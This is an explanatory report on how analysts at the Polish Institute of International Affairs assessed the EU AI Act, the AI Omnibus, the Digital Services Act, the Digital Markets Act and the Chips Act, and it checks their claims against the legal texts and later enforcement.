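# The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) on the EU AI Act and EU digital regulation

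## The institute and the EU laws it analyses

The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, from its Polish initials) is a state research institute in Warsaw that studies foreign policy. Since 2021 its analysts have published short papers on the European Union's main digital laws: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Chips Act. They assess whether a law will help or burden European companies, whether it will reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology, and what it means for Poland. Each paper is signed and expresses its analyst's view. The papers are not government statements, although the Polish government pays most of the institute's costs.

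### A state institute

Poland first set up an institute of this name in 1947, according to Jacek Wantoch-Rekowski's legal and financial study *The Polish Institute of International Affairs* (2023). The present institute is based on an act of parliament of 20 December 1996, which PISM's *Privacy and cookies* page cites as a legal basis along with a 2016 statute. The act, Kancelaria Sejmu's *Ustawa z dnia 20 grudnia 1996 r. o Polskim Instytucie Spraw Międzynarodowych* (1996), makes PISM a state body with its own legal personality and gives it seven tasks, including research, forecasting, training officials and informing the Polish public about international relations.

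The prime minister appoints and dismisses the director after consulting the foreign minister, who runs the competition for the post. The foreign minister also chooses the twelve members of PISM's Council, which approves the annual work plan. Under the act, as consolidated in 2020, the minister's formal supervision is limited to checking that PISM obeys the law and its own statute, and no article lets the minister approve or alter a paper before publication. A minister who disliked an analyst's conclusions could act only indirectly, through appointments or money.

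PISM gets most of its money from the state budget. Wantoch-Rekowski found that it planned for revenue of PLN 17.4 million in 2021 and PLN 20.3 million in 2023, with a state subsidy supplying 91% and 93% respectively. It expected only PLN 1.5 million a year from its own operations. Wantoch-Rekowski concludes that the institute could not function without the subsidy, and suggests that the foreign ministry could do the same work, much of which universities already do.

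That argument rests on cost and duplication. It does not settle whether officials inside a ministry would publish criticism of their own government's policy, as PISM's analysts sometimes do. A ministry would probably not have published *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* (June 2026), in which Aleksandra Wójtowicz listed Poland among the member states that favour deregulation and argued that deregulating EU digital law mainly benefits large American companies.

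Under the statute, PISM's analysts write on their own initiative or for the president, the speakers of both houses of parliament, the prime minister, and the ministers for foreign affairs, EU membership, the economy and defence. PISM works for other ministers, including the minister for digital affairs, and for parliamentary committees and party groups only as far as it can. *The Polish Institute of International Affairs*, a profile by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European research centres, calls PISM independent and gives its mission as promoting Polish foreign policy. In the United States, PISM's Washington office reports under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires disclosure from those who represent foreign interests. FARA's *Supplemental Statement* (2025) lists the institute as the foreign principal.

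### Formats and analysts

Two of PISM's publication formats are relevant here, the Bulletin and the Policy Paper. PISM has published the Bulletin frequently but irregularly since 2001. Each issue is a two-page analysis of one event by a member of the research staff. The short length leaves little room for references, and many of the factual claims have none. A Policy Paper is longer and ends with recommendations.

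Four analysts wrote the papers on EU digital law. Two of them, Stefania Kolarz and Oskar Szydłowski, assessed the first draft of the AI Act in *EU Proposes Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021). Szydłowski then covered semiconductors in *New Opportunities for the European Chip Industry* (2022).

Marta Makowska analyses the platform laws for PISM. Her Policy Paper *Internet Platforms in the EU's Focus* (2021) discussed the proposals for the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Two Bulletins from 2022 covered the negotiations: *Prospects for the Negotiations of the EU Digital Markets Act* and, in Polish, *Porozumienie w sprawie Aktu o Usługach Cyfrowych w UE*, on the agreement over the Digital Services Act.

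Wójtowicz writes on AI policy. Besides the June 2026 Bulletin, the relevant papers are *European Commission Announces Action Plan for an "AI Continent"* (2025) and the Policy Paper *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU* (2026).

### How an EU regulation is made

All four laws are regulations, which apply directly in every member state, unlike directives, which each country implements through its own laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected European Parliament each work out a position on it. Negotiators from the three institutions then try to agree on a common text in meetings called trilogues, and the Council and Parliament vote on the result.

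The Digital Markets Act went through these steps quickly. According to Makowska, the Commission presented its draft in December 2020, the Council adopted its position in November 2021 and Parliament in December 2021, and trilogues began in January 2022. The AI Act took longer. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, but the Council didn't adopt a position until December 2022, and Parliament didn't until June 2023, according to the EU information service European Sources Online. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

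An analysis written early in this process therefore describes a text that may change a good deal. Kolarz and Szydłowski published theirs eight weeks after the Commission's proposal and three years before the final law.

The AI Act applies directly, but Privacy Laws & Business pointed out in *European Parliament adopts the AI Act* that it may still need national legislation to supplement it. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office.

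### The four laws

**The AI Act**, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, which are set out in the European Commission's *Akt w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji*. Bans on certain practices took effect on 2 February 2025, and rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, on 2 August 2025. Most other duties were due in August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amends the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as Wójtowicz reports.

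The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers according to the risk they pose:

- *Unacceptable risk.* The Act bans eight practices outright. One is social scoring, the automated rating of citizens by their behaviour.
- *High risk.* Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is an example. Providers may sell such systems, but must first assess and reduce the risks, use good data, keep logs and documentation, and allow for human oversight.
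- *Transparency risk.* People who use a chatbot must know that they are dealing with a machine.
- *Minimal risk.* A spam filter carries no new duties. The European Commission places the great majority of AI systems now in use in the EU here.

PISM's analysts use different names for the transparency tier. Kolarz and Szydłowski call it low risk, and Wójtowicz uses both "medium" and "limited". Wójtowicz also writes that the Act classifies AI "models" by risk, which is a little misleading because the four tiers apply to systems, mostly according to their use. General-purpose models have separate rules on transparency and copyright, and the providers of models that may carry systemic risk must also assess and limit that risk. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, the tool is a high-risk system regardless of which rules apply to the model.

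**The Digital Services Act (DSA)** deals with illegal content, transparency and user safety on online platforms, and places heavier duties on larger platforms. The Commission proposed it on 15 December 2020, according to *New initiatives to regulate the digital platforms* by UKE, the Polish telecoms regulator. Negotiators agreed on the text on 22 April 2022.

**The Digital Markets Act (DMA)** sets advance rules of conduct for gatekeepers, the companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission proposed the DMA and the DSA on the same day, and negotiators agreed on the DMA shortly before the DSA. Both laws entered into force in November 2022.

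**The Chips Act**, Regulation (EU) 2023/1781, supports semiconductor production in Europe. The Commission announced it in February 2022, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Securing the supply of semiconductors to Europe*. It entered into force on 21 September 2023. Wójtowicz says it provides for €43 billion in investment.

### Digital sovereignty and the Brussels effect

Digital sovereignty is one of two ideas that run through nearly all the PISM papers. It is the ability of the EU, or of a single state, to run and regulate its digital economy without depending on foreign firms or governments. The analysts use the term loosely. A PISM paper from about 2020 applied it to infrastructure, describing EU plans to free European entities from reliance on technology giants based elsewhere. In 2021 Makowska connected it with regulating and taxing American platforms. By 2025 Wójtowicz was writing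 of "technological sovereignty", referring to computing capacity and critical technologies. A government can have power over the rules or ownership of the machines without having both. For example, it might regulate an American cloud provider strictly and still keep its public records on that provider's servers.

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Makowska describes two ways this might happen with the DSA. A global company may find it cheaper to run one content-removal policy everywhere, based on the relatively strict EU rules. Or a foreign government may write a similar law, as happened after the EU's 2018 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Neither outcome is certain. Kolarz and Szydłowski thought that companies might respond to the AI Act by withholding some services from the EU or building special models for its market, in which case the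 rules would not spread.

Poland has reasons both to want digital sovereignty and to be wary of it. It is a mid-sized economy with few large technology firms, and Wójtowicz counts it among the member states that depend heavily on EU funds for AI investment because both the state and private investors spend little. A European programme to build computing capacity brings in money that Poland would struggle to raise alone, but the benefits may go to other countries. Szydłowski expected Intel's planned European chip plants to go to Germany, France and Italy, with Polish companies hoping for work as subcontractors. The United States is also Poland's main military ally and an important investor. Makowska held that closer EU–US digital cooperation, including on cloud infrastructure, was in Poland's interest, and a policy of replacing American suppliers is hard to reconcile with such cooperation.

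Poland also has conflicting interests in the Brussels effect. Makowska argued that Poland would gain if more countries adopted rules like the DSA, since disinformation from accounts in authoritarian states spreads on global platforms and European law reaches only part of them. She also saw opportunities for small, technologically advanced Polish companies in a market where gatekeepers had less power. But compliance costs weigh most on small firms. Kolarz and Szydłowski reported that in 2021 Poland was one of 14 member states that wanted AI rules kept to the necessary minimum or replaced by non-binding instruments. The US government regards EU digital rules as an attack on American companies and has threatened high tariffs in response. Wójtowicz notes that Europeans also fear a smaller American military presence. A quarrel with the United States could therefore do Poland considerable harm,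 and it has few technology giants of its own that would gain from the rules.

### The papers in date order

| Date | Author | Law or plan | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2021 | Makowska | DSA and DMA | The EU can set the standard if it does not stifle innovation |
| 17 June 2021 | Kolarz and Szydłowski | AI Act (proposal) | Needed to protect rights, but may make EU firms less competitive |
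| 21 January 2022 | Szydłowski | Chips Act (planned) | Intel's investment would bring EU chip targets closer |
| 16 February 2022 | Makowska | DMA | Any harm to EU–US cooperation will be temporary |
| 16 May 2022 | Makowska | DSA | A pioneering law that will be hard to enforce |
| 17 April 2025 | Wójtowicz | AI Continent Action Plan | Little new, and unlikely to make the EU more competitive |
| 26 February 2026 | Wójtowicz | EU AI strategy | The EU copies the US and should specialise instead |
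| 26 June 2026 | Wójtowicz | AI Omnibus | Weakens EU influence and benefits American firms |

Makowska's June 2021 paper and Wójtowicz's February 2026 paper are Policy Papers, and the rest are Bulletins. Other PISM work mentions the same laws in passing. *A Technological Arms Race* (2021), for instance, is about the US-China contest over chips and mentions EU plans to cooperate with Taiwan and the US on supplies.

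There is a gap of almost three years between May 2022 and April 2025. General web searches found no PISM paper on the AI Act from 2022 to 2024, when the Council and Parliament negotiated and adopted it. One may well exist, because the searches did not cover the catalogue of PISM's digital library, to which the institute is still adding Bulletins. The missing years are important because negotiators added the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models during that time.

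## The AI Act: from the 2021 proposal to the 2026 Omnibus

PISM's two Bulletins on the AI Act seem to contradict each other. In June 2021 Stefania Kolarz and Oskar Szydłowski warned that the proposed law might hold back European companies, while in June 2026 Aleksandra Wójtowicz warned that weakening the law would hurt them. Both papers misdescribe the legal texts in places, and some of the errors affect their conclusions.

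### The 2021 Bulletin

Kolarz and Szydłowski thought that Europe needed the law to protect human rights and that it might set a world standard, as the GDPR had for personal data. Their doubts were mostly economic. They expected compliance to create a barrier to entry that only large companies could overcome, and to leave EU firms, including Polish ones, with less money for development and expansion abroad. They also expected American and Chinese companies to move ahead in applications that the EU banned and other countries did not.

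They also found the draft's criteria for assigning a system to a risk tier vague, and believed that the Commission could change the tiers freely, so developers could not plan around them. Another objection was that the draft gave people no special way to claim compensation when an AI system went wrong. They advised the Commission to set up new EU programmes for AI research and to encourage partners such as the United States to adopt similar standards, including through the WTO or the OECD. American cooperation looked possible at the time because the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had welcomed the proposal.

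The Bulletin describes 14 member states as wanting minimal or non-binding rules. These are probably Denmark and the 13 other states that signed *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, a position paper written before the Commission's proposal. Marek Zagórski, then the digital affairs minister, signed for Poland. The ministers were less opposed to binding law than the Bulletin suggests. They wanted self-regulation and voluntary labels to supplement existing legislation, and high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule", but they accepted a binding framework for serious risks that existing law did not cover. They also argued that a system's sector and application should not settle its risk level alone, and that regulators should consider how likely and severe the harm would be.

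### What the law says

The most serious mistake in the 2021 Bulletin concerns "black box" systems, which work out for themselves which variables matter, so that an outsider can hardly tell how they reached a result. Kolarz and Szydłowski wrote that the proposal classed these systems as high-risk, and they called this a significant limitation on innovation. Article 6 and the annexes of the proposal instead classified a system by its use, either as a safety component of a regulated product or in a listed area such as recruitment or credit scoring. The adopted Act does the same. A spam filter is therefore minimal-risk even if it is an opaque neural network, and a system that scores loan applicants is high-risk even if it is a small machine-learned decision tree that a bank clerk could follow on paper.

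Opacity does matter once a system is classed as high-risk. Articles 13 and 14 require that the company using the system can interpret its output and that a person can oversee it, and an opaque recruitment tool will be harder to make compliant than a simple one. The Bulletin's concern is therefore partly valid, but it applies to far fewer products than the Bulletin implied.

The complaint about vague criteria holds up better. Saying that the Commission could update the categories freely was an exaggeration, since Article 7 of the draft let it add only uses within the listed areas, and only after weighing set criteria. But the boundaries were unclear. The adopted Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, which is close to what the 14 states had asked for. Companies must judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. The amending regulation, the European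 Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rewrites the definition of a "safety component" because the original was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems were high-risk.

The adopted Act treats small firms more leniently than the draft did when it comes to fines. The 6% of worldwide turnover that the Bulletin mentions was the draft's ceiling for banned practices and breaches of the data-quality rules, with 4% for most other breaches. Article 99 of the Act sets 7% for banned practices and 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties. Both texts pair each percentage with a fixed sum. Under the draft, the higher of the two was the limit for every company, but under the Act the lower one is the limit for small and medium-sized firms. A company with a turnover of €5 million that broke the high-risk rules could have been fined up to €20 million under the draft, or €30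 million if it broke the data-quality rules. Under the Act, the maximum is €150,000. This removes much of the financial risk for the small firms that Kolarz and Szydłowski were worried about, though it doesn't reduce the cost of complying.

Parliament and the Council also added remedies. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in it. Neither article provides compensation, so the Bulletin's criticism on that point still stands. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a job applicant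 wrongly rejected by a program.

Two smaller statements in the Bulletin are doubtful. It reports that Google and Microsoft had announced a court challenge to the proposal, but EU courts review adopted acts, not proposals. It also gives biometrics as an example of an application the EU would ban completely, although it correctly explains earlier that the ban covered only real-time identification by law enforcement in public spaces, with exceptions.

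### The AI Omnibus and its origins

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Wójtowicz's Bulletin came out on 26 June, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and has been in force since 27 July.

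Wójtowicz traces the Omnibus to a change in EU economic policy and to outside pressure. The policy changed after two former Italian prime ministers, Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, wrote reports on competitiveness and the single market. The Commission concluded from them that EU rules cost companies too much. The pressure came from the US government and from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and X. Wójtowicz cites a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 33% more than two years earlier. The figure covers all the industry's lobbying there, so it does not show how much the industry spent lobbying on the Omnibus.

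Wójtowicz understates Poland's role, mentioning only that Poland and Denmark favour deregulation. On 6 June 2025, while Poland held the Council presidency, its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to pause parts of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. The Polish digital ministry later noted in *Podsumowanie wyników konsultacji Omnibus cyfrowy i Omnibus AI*, its summary of a public consultation, that the Commission had taken up elements of the Polish presidency's report on simplification, such as more relief for small firms and a European regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems. Poland and Denmark had both signed the 14-state paper before the Act existed, so American pressure can't fully explain their position.

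The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by saying that technical standards were late, that member states were slow to set up their authorities, and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. Technical standards turn a general legal requirement, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, into something an engineer can test. Wójtowicz agrees that the standards were late and that this put the high-risk rules in jeopardy, but she does not say whether the EU should have kept the August 2026 date regardless. Keeping it would have left companies to interpret the requirements on their own, which is easier for a firm with a large legal department.

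Her stronger criticism is that the Commission prepared the Omnibus without a full impact assessment or the required public consultations. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) makes a similar criticism and gives the Commission's defence that the changes were technical and left no real alternatives to compare. That defence is hard to accept because one of the changes postpones protections for job applicants and borrowers by more than a year.

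Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) report in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, that the Commission expected its whole digital package, including changes to data and cybersecurity law, to save about €5 billion by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre points out that this estimate ignores new costs. One proposal would have let companies skip registration in an EU database if they judged their own systems exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission put the saving at €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total, and did not count the cost of weaker oversight. Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal and kept a shorter form of registration.

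### Checking the 2026 Bulletin

Wójtowicz gives the new high-risk dates of December 2027 and August 2028 correctly, but her description of the old timetable is misleading. She writes that the high-risk duties were to begin taking effect in August 2026, which was true of the listed areas. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the original Act set 2 August 2027. Those manufacturers therefore gained one year, not the two that a reader of the Bulletin would assume. She also says, wrongly, that the Omnibus weakened the Act before it entered into force. The Act was already in force and its bans applied, though the high-risk part did not yet apply.

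Article 10 of the 2024 Act required providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The Omnibus leaves that wording unchanged. Wójtowicz is therefore wrong that high-risk systems were originally "required to be free of bias", and the change from a guarantee to mere effort, which she presents as an important reduction in liability, did not happen. Freedom from bias would have been an impossible standard, because common definitions of fairness can conflict.

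The duty on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge staff need to use AI safely, changed in substance. Companies that provide or use AI systems previously had to ensure a sufficient level of it, as far as they could. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission had wanted to go further and replace the companies' duty with a task for itself and the member states. Wójtowicz calls the new rule a "commitment", which sounds voluntary, but it is still a legal obligation.

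Wójtowicz is right that more companies may now use sensitive data, such as information on ethnic origin or health, to look for bias. The 2024 Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. A company must show that synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it when the work is finished. Wójtowicz's conclusion that the change conflicts with the GDPR goes too far, because the GDPR allows EU law to make exceptions for a substantial public interest, the ground the European Parliament and Council invoke. A fair concern is whether authorities can enforce these conditions across so many more companies.

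Two provisions took effect on 2 December 2026. The first is the new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems made for this purpose and general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable. Wójtowicz links the ban to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot on X. The second is the duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. The extension to 2 December applied only to this duty, and only for products already on the market before 2 August. Wójtowicz describes it more broadly, as extra time for systems with transparency duties.

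### Example: a Polish firm that sells CV-screening software

Suppose a Polish company with 40 employees and a turnover of €5 million sells software that scores and ranks job applicants. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment, so the software is high-risk. The high-risk rules require the company, before selling it, to set up risk and quality management, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. The company then assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector, and registers the product. Employers who buy the software also have duties, including telling applicants that they are using it.

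| | Original AI Act | After the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties begin | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Unchanged product is exempt if first sold before | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Exemption ends for products meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Quality management | Full system | Simplified version allowed |
| Staff AI literacy | Ensure a sufficient level | Support its development |
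| Maximum fine for breaching high-risk duties | €150,000 | €150,000 |

The exemption in the second row may matter more than the delay. A rival that launches a similar product in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Software changes often, so many products will eventually lose the exemption. But a company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 could compete for years with others that spent nothing. The exemption is therefore good evidence for Wójtowicz's argument that the Omnibus penalises firms that had prepared, although she does not mention it.

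A human decision at the end of the process does not necessarily take the company's product out of the high-risk tier. Asseco, a large Polish software company, suggested otherwise in XYZ's *EU softens AI rules in bid to boost competitiveness*, giving the initial screening of job applications as an example. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not systems that profile people, and software that scores candidates on their likely performance profiles them. The Omnibus did not change this rule. Data protection and anti-discrimination law also apply to the software throughout the delay.

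President Karol Nawrocki signed Poland's AI supervision law on 24 July 2026, creating a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence to police the market. Its powers to inspect and fine companies took effect on 28 October, according to *Poland's AI Act Enforcement Law*, a guide by the law firm Dudkowiak. The commission can't enforce the duties for high-risk AI systems until they begin to apply in December 2027.

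### Who gains from the delay

Wójtowicz concludes that the main winners are the largest AI providers, almost all of them American, which lobbied hardest and whose models dominate high-risk applications. In her view, European companies lost the predictable rules they had invested in, and with them the advantage of certifying that they met the highest standards.

She gives no market figures for the claim about dominance, and the structure of the Act raises doubts about it. The high-risk duties fall mainly on whoever sells the finished system, which may be an American company, a Polish software house or a German maker of medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models, which most directly affect the large American developers, kept their original dates. The Omnibus also reserves some relief for smaller companies, extending simplified documentation and lower maximum fines to "small mid-caps",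 firms that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

Polish business groups mostly wanted the delay, or a longer one. According to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, the Polish Chamber of Commerce and AI Chamber, an industry group, joined Meta and the American Chamber of Commerce in asking for an unconditional two-year postponement of every part of the Act that did not yet apply. Lewiatan (2025), an employers' confederation, complained that the Commission's proposal did not give Europe the clarity or competitive edge it needed. After negotiators agreed on the final version, ZPP, another employers' group, wrote in *Komentarz w sprawie uproszczenia zasad wdrażania AI Act w ramach pakietu Digital* (2026) that it welcomed the fixed dates because they make it easier to plan investments and budgets. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to the availability of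 standards, which would have been much less predictable.

These groups don't speak for every company. A firm that prepared early has different interests from competitors that did not, and an association with both as members may well side with the majority. The Jacques Delors Centre also supports part of Wójtowicz's case, arguing that firms which had already adapted may have to pay to adapt again, and that large technology companies are best placed to exploit loopholes and uncertainty. But neither paper shows that American providers gain more than European ones. The delay seems more likely to help any provider that was not ready, wherever it is based, and to disadvantage those that were.

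Wójtowicz's other main conclusion is that the Omnibus weakens the Brussels effect, since other governments have less reason to copy a law that the EU itself postpones. This is plausible regardless of who profits. But a government considering the European model could also conclude that it should have standards ready before it sets a deadline.

### Why the emphasis changed

The simplest explanation for the difference between the Bulletins is that different people wrote them, and the institute had no official position to reverse. One Bulletin on each side is too few to show how much of the difference is due to the change of writers. Kolarz and Szydłowski might have criticised the Omnibus too.

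Relations with the United States had also changed. In 2021 the Bulletin treated Washington as a possible partner in setting standards, but doubted that the US would accept the EU's definition of high risk. By 2026 the US government was threatening tariffs over EU digital rules, so relaxing those rules could look like a concession. This helps to explain why Wójtowicz writes so much about the EU's authority as a regulator. It does less to explain her claim that European companies will suffer, because whether that is true doesn't depend on who asked for the changes.

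Timing better explains that claim. A new rule imposes costs that companies have not yet paid. Once they have hired staff and redesigned products to comply, postponing the rule does not return the money, and it removes their advantage over less careful competitors. One can therefore believe both that the Act was too burdensome in 2021 and that delaying it in 2026 was unfair to companies that had prepared. The two Bulletins are compatible on this point, and both present the law as necessary to protect fundamental rights.

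Both papers also predict an advantage for large companies, in 2021 because only they could afford to follow the rules and in 2026 because they gain most from relaxing them. Both predictions could be true if large firms cope better with any change in the law. In that case, a small Polish company would benefit most from rules that stay the same for several years, with standards that are ready before the deadline.

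## Online platforms and chips: the DMA, the DSA and the Chips Act

Unlike the AI Act, the DMA and the DSA put their heaviest duties on the largest companies, none of which is Polish. Poland therefore had less reason to worry about compliance costs and more reason to care about who would enforce the rules. Marta Makowska's papers on the two laws explain well why the EU wanted them, but she expected far less American opposition than there has been. In his Bulletin on chips, Oskar Szydłowski placed most of his hopes in one Intel investment, which Intel later cancelled.

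### Why the EU wrote rules in advance

Makowska's June 2021 Policy Paper for PISM starts from the weakness of ordinary competition law. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own services in search results, and more than €4.3 billion in 2018 over its Android operating system. Google's revenue in 2018 was more than $130 billion. Competition cases take years, and Makowska thought the fines neither reduced Google's advantage nor made up for the harm to its competitors.

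Merger control had not helped much either. Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had bought about 1,000 companies since 2000, and about 90% of these deals fell below the thresholds for review because the acquired companies had low turnover. Makowska cited Instagram and WhatsApp, both now owned by Facebook's parent company, Meta, as examples of lost competitors. The Commission did review the WhatsApp purchase and approved it in 2014, so it is not a good example of the threshold problem. Makowska also recognised, as an argument against strict limits, that some founders start companies hoping to sell them to a large platform.

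The DMA replaces part of this slow process with a list of rules. In a competition case, the Commission has to define a market and prove that a company dominates it and has abused that position. Under the DMA, it designates the company as a gatekeeper once and then only has to show that the company broke a listed rule. For example, Amazon may not use unpublished data about the shops on its marketplace to compete with them.

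The law does much less about acquisitions. Gatekeepers must inform the Commission of planned purchases, but the Commission can block these under the DMA only temporarily, and only if the gatekeeper has systematically broken the rules. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice also stopped the Commission from reviewing small deals at the request of national authorities that lacked the power to review them. Makowska's advice to update the merger rules for digital markets is therefore still relevant.

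### What Poland wanted

The member states disagreed about how liable platforms should be for what their users post. Austria, France and Germany wanted more liability, and in 2018 France and Germany had asked for a rule requiring the largest platforms to remove illegal content within an hour. Poland belonged to the D9+, a group of ten mostly smaller states that wanted to keep the existing exemption from liability. They feared that platforms would otherwise rely on automatic filters, which would delete lawful posts and could particularly harm minorities.

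Makowska advised Poland to build a coalition to give national authorities a larger role in supervising platforms and selecting gatekeepers. She also wanted Poland to seek lighter duties for small platforms and oppose any general duty to monitor content.

Poland got the last two in the DSA. Article 8 rules out a general monitoring duty, and small firms are exempt from most of the duties specific to online platforms. Poland got little on the DMA. The Commission alone enforces that law, although national competition authorities may investigate and pass on what they find. Three or more states may also ask the Commission to consider designating a company. According to Makowska, the United States had also favoured a single enforcer because it would make it easier for the largest companies to operate in the EU.

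### Which companies became gatekeepers

The proposed test for a gatekeeper included having 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Makowska's 2021 paper leaves out the financial part of the test, but her February 2022 Bulletin includes it. The Commission proposed a minimum annual turnover of €6.5 billion in the European Economic Area, with market value as an alternative measure. Parliament wanted €8 billion in turnover or €80 billion in market value, and the final law set the thresholds at €7.5 billion or €75 billion.

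In 2021 Makowska expected the DMA's gatekeeper test to cover the five American giants, probably the German software company SAP, and perhaps Booking.com, Spotify or Airbnb. She expected no Chinese platform to qualify, and repeated in 2022 that Chinese companies had too small a share of the European market. In September 2023 the Commission designated the five American companies and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as gatekeepers. It added Booking in May 2024.

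ByteDance argued that it was a challenger to the established platforms and that its market value came mainly from its business in China, but the EU's General Court rejected its case in July 2024. Makowska could perhaps have foreseen the designation, as TikTok had announced in September 2020 that it had 100 million monthly users across Europe.

Booking.com is based in Amsterdam, but its parent company is American, so none of these seven gatekeepers has a European parent. This makes it easier for the US government to present the DMA as a law against American companies.

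The DSA's list of very large platforms and search engines is more mixed. Peers (2026) points out in *Digital Services Act* that nearly half of the companies on it are not American. These include the Chinese retailers AliExpress, Temu and Shein, and the German retailer Zalando. Services also qualify for this list at about 45 million monthly users, but there is no financial test. The Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026.

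### Fines so far

The fines that the Commission had imposed by late 2026 include these:

| Date | Law | Company | Fine | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DMA | Apple | €500 million | Kept app developers from steering users to cheaper offers |
| April 2025 | DMA | Meta | €200 million | Made users either pay or accept the combining of their data |
| December 2025 | DSA | X | €120 million | Misleading verification marks and poor access to data |
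| July 2026 | DSA | AliExpress | €550 million | Failed to stop sales of illegal and unsafe goods |
| July 2026 | DMA | Google | €890 million | Favoured its own services in search and restricted app developers |

The AliExpress fine was the largest under the DSA up to then, according to Stan (2026) in *AliExpress fine*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* that Google's fine was its first under the DMA.

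The Google decision is a good test of Makowska's argument because part of the decision deals with much the same conduct as the 2017 case. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found that Google Search ranks Google's own services, including shopping, flights, trains and lodging, more favourably than other companies' services. The earlier investigation lasted from November 2010 to June 2017. The investigation under the DMA was faster, at 28 months, but still exceeded the DMA's 12-month target.

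*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the search part of Google's fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of its parent company, Alphabet. The DMA allows up to 10%. If Makowska was right that a fine of €2.42 billion did not reduce Google's advantage, one less than a fifth of that size is unlikely to do so. The order to stop favouring nine services could matter more if Google complies and the order survives any appeal.

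### The DSA and its enforcement problems

Makowska's May 2022 Bulletin, *EU Agrees the Digital Services Act*, lists the duties of the largest platforms. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or disinformation, pay for an external audit every year, and give regulators and researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Two details in the Bulletin differ from the final text of the DSA. Makowska wrote that in a crisis, such as a war or pandemic, the Commission could force platforms to remove selected content or accounts for up to three months. Article 36 lets the Commission demand action, but the platform chooses the measures. This difference matters because of later claims that the DSA lets officials in Brussels censor posts. The Bulletin also says that the largest platforms would pay a supervisory fee of up to 0.05%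 of turnover to fund about 200 Commission staff. The final text caps the fee at 0.05% of net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing.

Makowska's main concern was that the DSA did not clearly divide powers between the Commission and national authorities, especially where it overlaps with data protection law. She expected lawsuits over this and over the meaning of vague terms. Companies have sued, but many of the cases are about whether the company belongs on the list of very large platforms. Peers reports that Zalando and Amazon both lost in the General Court and have appealed. The courts have yet to clarify how the DSA relates to national laws on the same subjects, so Makowska may still prove right.

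### American opposition

In February 2022 Makowska thought rules covering only American companies might weaken EU–US cooperation for a time. She expected cooperation to recover because both sides wanted to limit China's technological power, and thought the DMA might speed up similar US legislation. Three months later she wrote that other countries could not openly criticise the DSA, because its central purpose was to keep users safe.

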